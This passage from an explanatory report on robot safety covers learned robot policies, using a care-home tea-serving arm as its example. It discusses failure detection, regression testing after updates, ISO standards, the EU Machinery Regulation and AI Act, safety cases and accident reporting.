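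Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two Franka arms. They used about 2,000 test runs for the simulated tasks but only 50 for the real ones. They also disturbed the robots, raising the camera by 10 centimetres mid-run in simulation. On the real robots, they pulled at the towel, crumpled it beforehand and added a blue spatula, or replaced it with a green towel that the robot had never seen.

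Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing in both settings. These figures use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so a designer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The result is still impressive for a method given no examples of failure. The method takes about 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier method, which compares 256 predicted movements at every step, took 1.45 seconds per step and usually detected a failure only after a successful run would have ended.

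The changed surroundings caused more trouble on the real robots. With the original threshold, several versions of the method flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. The researchers could correct this by setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new surroundings, but a robot in someone's home can't collect such runs before its first handover there. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes having a model that interprets images and text examine each anomaly and dismiss the harmless ones. This should reduce false alarms, but the model could dismiss a real danger.

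In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, FAIL-Detect's alarm often coincides with the failure, for instance when the square slips out of the gripper. The robot can still pick up a dropped square, but an alarm that late would not prevent a mug of hot tea from spilling. FAIL-Detect also learns what is normal from successful runs. If the arm regularly moved the mug close past people's faces in runs that counted as successful because the tea was delivered, the method would treat that movement as normal.

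### Learning after approval

When a policy learns from new experience, the old version's injury-free hours no longer put an upper limit on the new version's injury rate. Suppose the fleet of 100 robots receives an update every month. Each version then works for only about 33,000 hours, so even if nobody is hurt, its own record can't show that the rate is below 90 injuries per million hours.

Updating a robot's policy can also invalidate its warning system, even if the warning system itself hasn't changed. Feldman and colleagues calibrate their warning system on the errors of one policy. A new policy may fail in new ways, in which case the old miss rate no longer applies.

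The simplest remedy is to freeze the version that passed the tests. The robots can keep recording spills and near misses, but the developers train a new version elsewhere and test it before release. Gao and colleagues also separate releasing a version from activating it on a robot, so a care home could keep the old one until its staff are ready. If the robot also keeps notes on its mishaps, as RAX does, the developers have to freeze the notes too, or test any changes to them.

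Before releasing a new version, developers can run *regression tests*, which check that an update has not brought back an old fault. Every past incident can become a test. If someone was scalded after reaching early for the mug, the test repeats the early reach with a dummy hand and cold water. Playing the old camera recording to the new policy takes less work, but it only shows the policy's first move, because the recording no longer matches the scene once the new policy moves the arm differently.

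These tests are probably the most dependable way to learn from a single accident, because they need only one example. But they protect only against known accidents, and a policy trained on the test cases may pass without learning to avoid similar accidents. Developers should vary the details, such as the height of the chair or the direction of the reach, and keep some variations out of the training data.

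A *staged release* limits the number of people exposed to a mistake that the tests missed. The developers might update ten robots, wait a month and then update the rest. Ten robots work about 3,300 hours in that time. If they injured someone about once every 1,100 hours, the developers would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury. This would catch a disastrous update, but not one that raised the rate from one to ten injuries per million hours. Protective stops and spills on the saucer are more frequent, so the developers would notice a change in them sooner. But they would then be relying on those events to rise and fall with injuries, and an update can change that relationship too.

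Some evidence can remain valid after an update. If the protective stop runs on separate hardware and does not depend on the policy, its calculated failure rate stays the same when the policy changes. Engineers still have to check that the new version stays within the conditions they assumed for the stop, such as the weight the arm carries. A robot that has learned to serve a full teapot instead of a mug may need more distance to stop.

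## Standards and law for robots whose safety depends on learning

A care home that buys a robot arm to serve tea can't run these tests itself. It has to rely on what the maker was required to prove and on whoever checked the evidence, and often nobody outside the company has checked it.

### Standards, certificates and two kinds of law

| Kind of rule | Who has to follow it | What it does for the tea arm |
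|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Gives methods and limits for design and testing |
| Certification | Makers who want a certificate, or whose product legally needs one | Confirms that a particular version met a particular standard |
| Product law | The maker, importer and seller | Requires a safe design before sale and corrections afterwards |
| Workplace law | The employer | Requires safe conditions for staff |

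In the EU, a maker that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has listed for this purpose, can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that the method meets those requirements. However, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition of the main robot standard, carries a notice that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

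The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will become the EU's main product law for robots on 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The maker must assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and design the machine to remove or reduce them. It then writes technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, the maker does all of this itself. Buyers receive the declaration or a link to it, but the maker has to show the technical documentation only to a national authority that asks for it. The maker must keep both documents for at least ten years. An authority can also demand the source code if it needs it to check compliance.

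The Regulation excludes machines built for temporary use in research laboratories and household appliances covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A tea arm sold to care homes seems to be ordinary machinery, but the maker of a version for private kitchens might argue that it is a household appliance, a term the Regulation does not define.

In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale, so workplace law matters more. Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and a voluntary standard can serve as evidence that a hazard is recognised. The US version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that work on adopting the new edition was under way. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a 2026 standard on the responsibilities of companies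 that use mobile robots.

When a robot arm pours tea in a care home, workplace rules protect the nurse who refills the teapot. Residents are not employees, so their protection depends mainly on product law, care home rules and the manufacturer's fear of being sued.

### Which standard covers a tea-serving arm

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, a task and a workplace. The new editions incorporate the requirements for collaborative applications from ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits described earlier. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 now also contains cybersecurity requirements and clearer requirements for safety functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that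 Part 2 explicitly covers the objects a robot handles and its intended use, which the 2011 edition only implied. An integrator whose robot passes hot castings to a worker therefore has to consider the castings as well as the arm.

The tea arm falls outside this standard, even if its maker buys an industrial arm that complies with Part 1, because ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, aids for disabled people, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Compliance would still be useful evidence about the arm's brakes and stop function, but not about whether it can serve tea safely.

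The relevant standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots for personal and professional use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. The current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO had a final draft of the next edition in its approval phase, so a maker designing an arm now should probably follow the draft as well.

When experts proposed a standard for robots that must balance to stay upright, such as humanoids, no ISO standard covered their use in industry. ISO 10218 did not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing machines, and ISO 13482 did not apply to industrial sites. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, with a target publication date of 2028. Its scope is limited to industrial environments, so it won't cover humanoids in homes.

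ISO (2026) also lists a working draft, ISO 25874, with requirements common to service and industrial robots. The standard could eventually help with robots used in both settings, but this early draft may still change a great deal.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation deals with learning directly. Several of its requirements would shape the tea arm:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends.
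- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, and this includes changes during a learning phase.
- A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep these data for a year.

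The second requirement would probably stop a learned filter from raising the arm's speed limit when it classifies the person as slow-moving, but it would still allow the filter to make the arm more cautious.

Learning can also change who assesses the robot. The European Union requires a *notified body*, an outside organisation authorised by a member state, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function. The requirement also covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then examines only those systems. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirm that the maker cannot avoid this step by following a standard.

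The maker can choose whether the notified body examines a specimen of the design, approves the maker's whole quality system, or verifies each unit. Quality-system approval may suit a company that updates its software often, because it covers how the company develops and tests new versions as well as the version on sale.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those that finish training before sale. Suppose the tea arm has a camera system that detects hands and triggers the protective stop, and its network never changes after it leaves the factory. The maker needs a notified body for that system on the broader reading, but may not on the narrower one.

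The wording somewhat supports the narrow reading, because the Regulation elsewhere refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to how its behaviour will evolve once on the market. But the broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen network can fail to detect a hand in an unfamiliar glove just as a changing one can. Until there is an official answer, a careful maker should plan for an outside assessment. The Commission's guide to the Regulation, which IBF Solutions expects in the last quarter of 2026, may help clarify the question.

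### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. These duties would have applied directly to AI safety components in machines, in addition to the Machinery Regulation's requirements.

The European Union changed this in July 2026 with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law moved machinery to a list of products that are subject to only a few articles of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a maker should not need two assessments, but that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

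| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for a list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The December 2027 date could still affect some care robots, because the list of sensitive uses includes emotion recognition. If the tea arm analysed residents' faces to judge whether they were frightened, that function might fall directly under the AI Act.

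A joint industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), also asked the EU to delay those parts of the Machinery Regulation. The July 2026 law did not delay them, and IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists every change up to 27 July 2026, shows no new starting date. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety functions for up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that the Regulation had no harmonised standards for AI yet. Makers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those are also late.

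### Keeping the learned policy outside the safety function

Most makers can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the safety functions separate from the learned policy. The policy moves the mug, while conventional software and hardware limit the arm's speed and stop it when someone comes too close. The policy then performs no safety function, so the rule on self-evolving safety functions does not apply to it.

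Keeping the stop separate from the learned policy also has good engineering reasons behind it. The stop's calculated failure rate can stay valid after the policy is updated. The notified body, if the maker needs one, can examine a few thousand lines of code instead of a network with billions of parameters. The proof behind the collision shield described earlier also depends on this separation.

A certified stop can't recognise hot tea, and stopping won't keep a tilted mug from emptying into someone's lap. The Machinery Regulation also covers these dangers. Nothing the machine holds may fall, even if the power fails, and the maker must take steps to eliminate the risk of injury from hot materials. An emergency stop must not create additional risks.

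Conventional engineering can handle more of these cases without learning than the objection suggests. A tilt sensor can detect that the mug is tipping, a thermometer can keep the arm from picking up tea that is too hot, and a spring can hold the gripper closed during a power cut. But none of these can distinguish a four-year-old from an adult. If the arm relies on a learned camera system for that, the system performs a safety function, and the separation no longer holds.

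Keeping learned components out of the safety function is harder still for a humanoid, because it needs its balance controller to stop safely. If that controller is a learned policy, it has to be part of the safety function, though a simpler conventional controller might take over long enough to make the robot kneel.

The rules may also give makers a reason to mislabel what their software does. Under the AI Act's new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the provider determines that purpose. The European Union says that functions meant solely for convenience or user assistance don't count, so a company could describe its child detector as a convenience feature that adjusts the height at which the robot hands over objects. However, the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so the company's label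 alone should not decide whether the detector counts. A better test is whether the robot would still be safe enough with the component switched off.

### A safety case for the tea arm

A *safety case* consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose a test report shows that the arm stopped within 0.3 seconds in 1,000 trials. This supports a claim about residents' safety only if the maker can explain why 0.3 seconds is short enough and why the trials resembled real handovers.

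The main claim for the tea arm might be that this version injures someone less than once in 100,000 handovers when serving tea at a table to adults whom staff have approved. The claim needs these details because the evidence may not apply to a heavier teapot, a resident in bed or a child. Confirming it by observation alone would take about 300,000 handovers without an injury, so the maker has to build it from smaller claims.

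| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm doesn't hit or squeeze anyone too hard | A speed limit works independently of the policy | Force and pressure measurements, and a calculated failure rate | Residents are frailer than the adults behind the force limits |
| A spill doesn't scald | The arm refuses tea above a set temperature, and the mug has a lid | Thermometer tests, spills onto a dummy, and data on burns to thin skin | A resident removes the lid and someone tops up the mug from a kettle |
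| The mug doesn't fall in a power cut | A spring keeps the gripper closed | Repeated power cuts with a full mug | The spring also traps a finger |
| Only approved adults receive tea | A member of staff starts each handover | Observation during a supervised trial | A visiting grandchild reaches for the mug |
| Updates don't weaken the other claims | The policy can't change the safety settings | Regression tests on every version | The new version carries heavier objects |

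The claim about scalds depends on cooler tea and a lid rather than on better AI. The European Union likewise expects makers of all machinery to remove hazards through design first, then add protection, and only then warn users about the hazards that remain. Some residents will complain that their tea is too cool, and the home may have to decide whether a robot should serve hot tea at all.

The table contains no safety critic. The maker can still install one, and it may well prevent some spills, but the main claim doesn't depend on it. If the maker removed the lid and the temperature limit and relied on the critic to catch any spill, the critic would have to meet the standard of a safety function, and the critics described earlier fall far short of that standard.

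A safety case is weaker when the company selling the robot writes it, as usually happens, because the company has little reason to search for flaws in its own argument. An independent reviewer is therefore most useful for the last column of the table, especially a reviewer who knows how care homes work and can anticipate a case like the grandchild. The Machinery Regulation does not require a safety case, but a maker could use one to organise the risk assessment and technical documentation that it does require.

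### After the sale

If the arm scalds a resident, the maker's duties under the Machinery Regulation depend on the cause. A maker with reason to believe that its machine does not comply with the regulation must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the maker must inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold the machine. An injury alone does not trigger these duties, so a maker who decides that the resident simply dropped the mug may conclude that it has nothing to report. The same applies to near misses. The maker therefore has a good deal of say over whether anyone else hears of an accident its machine caused.

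The rules should become stricter by August 2028. New AI requirements in machinery law will have to include the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, according to a note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). These duties will apply to high-risk AI systems, so a scald by a robot arm whose AI falls outside that class might still go unreported.

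US employers must report a work-related death to the federal safety agency within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The agency publishes short accounts of severe injuries, so other robot makers can read about them. These accounts would not include a scalded resident, because the duty to report covers only employees.

The most useful record of an accident is the robot's own log, which could show what the arm detected in the seconds before a spill and why it kept moving. The European Union requires makers to keep the safety log, but only to demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. Other makers have no right to see it, and authorities must protect commercially confidential information.

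Every five years, EU countries must send the Commission data on accidents and serious close calls involving the riskier categories of machinery. The Commission uses the data to decide which categories need stricter assessment. Repeated serious accidents of a similar kind are one ground for requiring assessment by a notified body. Another is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, which is probably why learned safety functions already require it, before they have much of an accident record.

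The first reports were due in July 2025. Four months later, nine countries had still not sent theirs, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* by CECE, the association of European construction equipment makers. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* says that participants at a meeting in April 2026 stressed the need to distinguish accidents caused by poor design from those caused by misuse, and noted that the available data were limited.

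The Commission has to publish a summary only every five years, which is too late for a maker whose gripper has the same fault as a competitor's. Recall notices come out sooner. A notice that a gripper opened during a power cut and dropped a hot drink would be enough for another company's engineers to check their own gripper. But it would not contain the sensor readings that developers need to train a safety critic.
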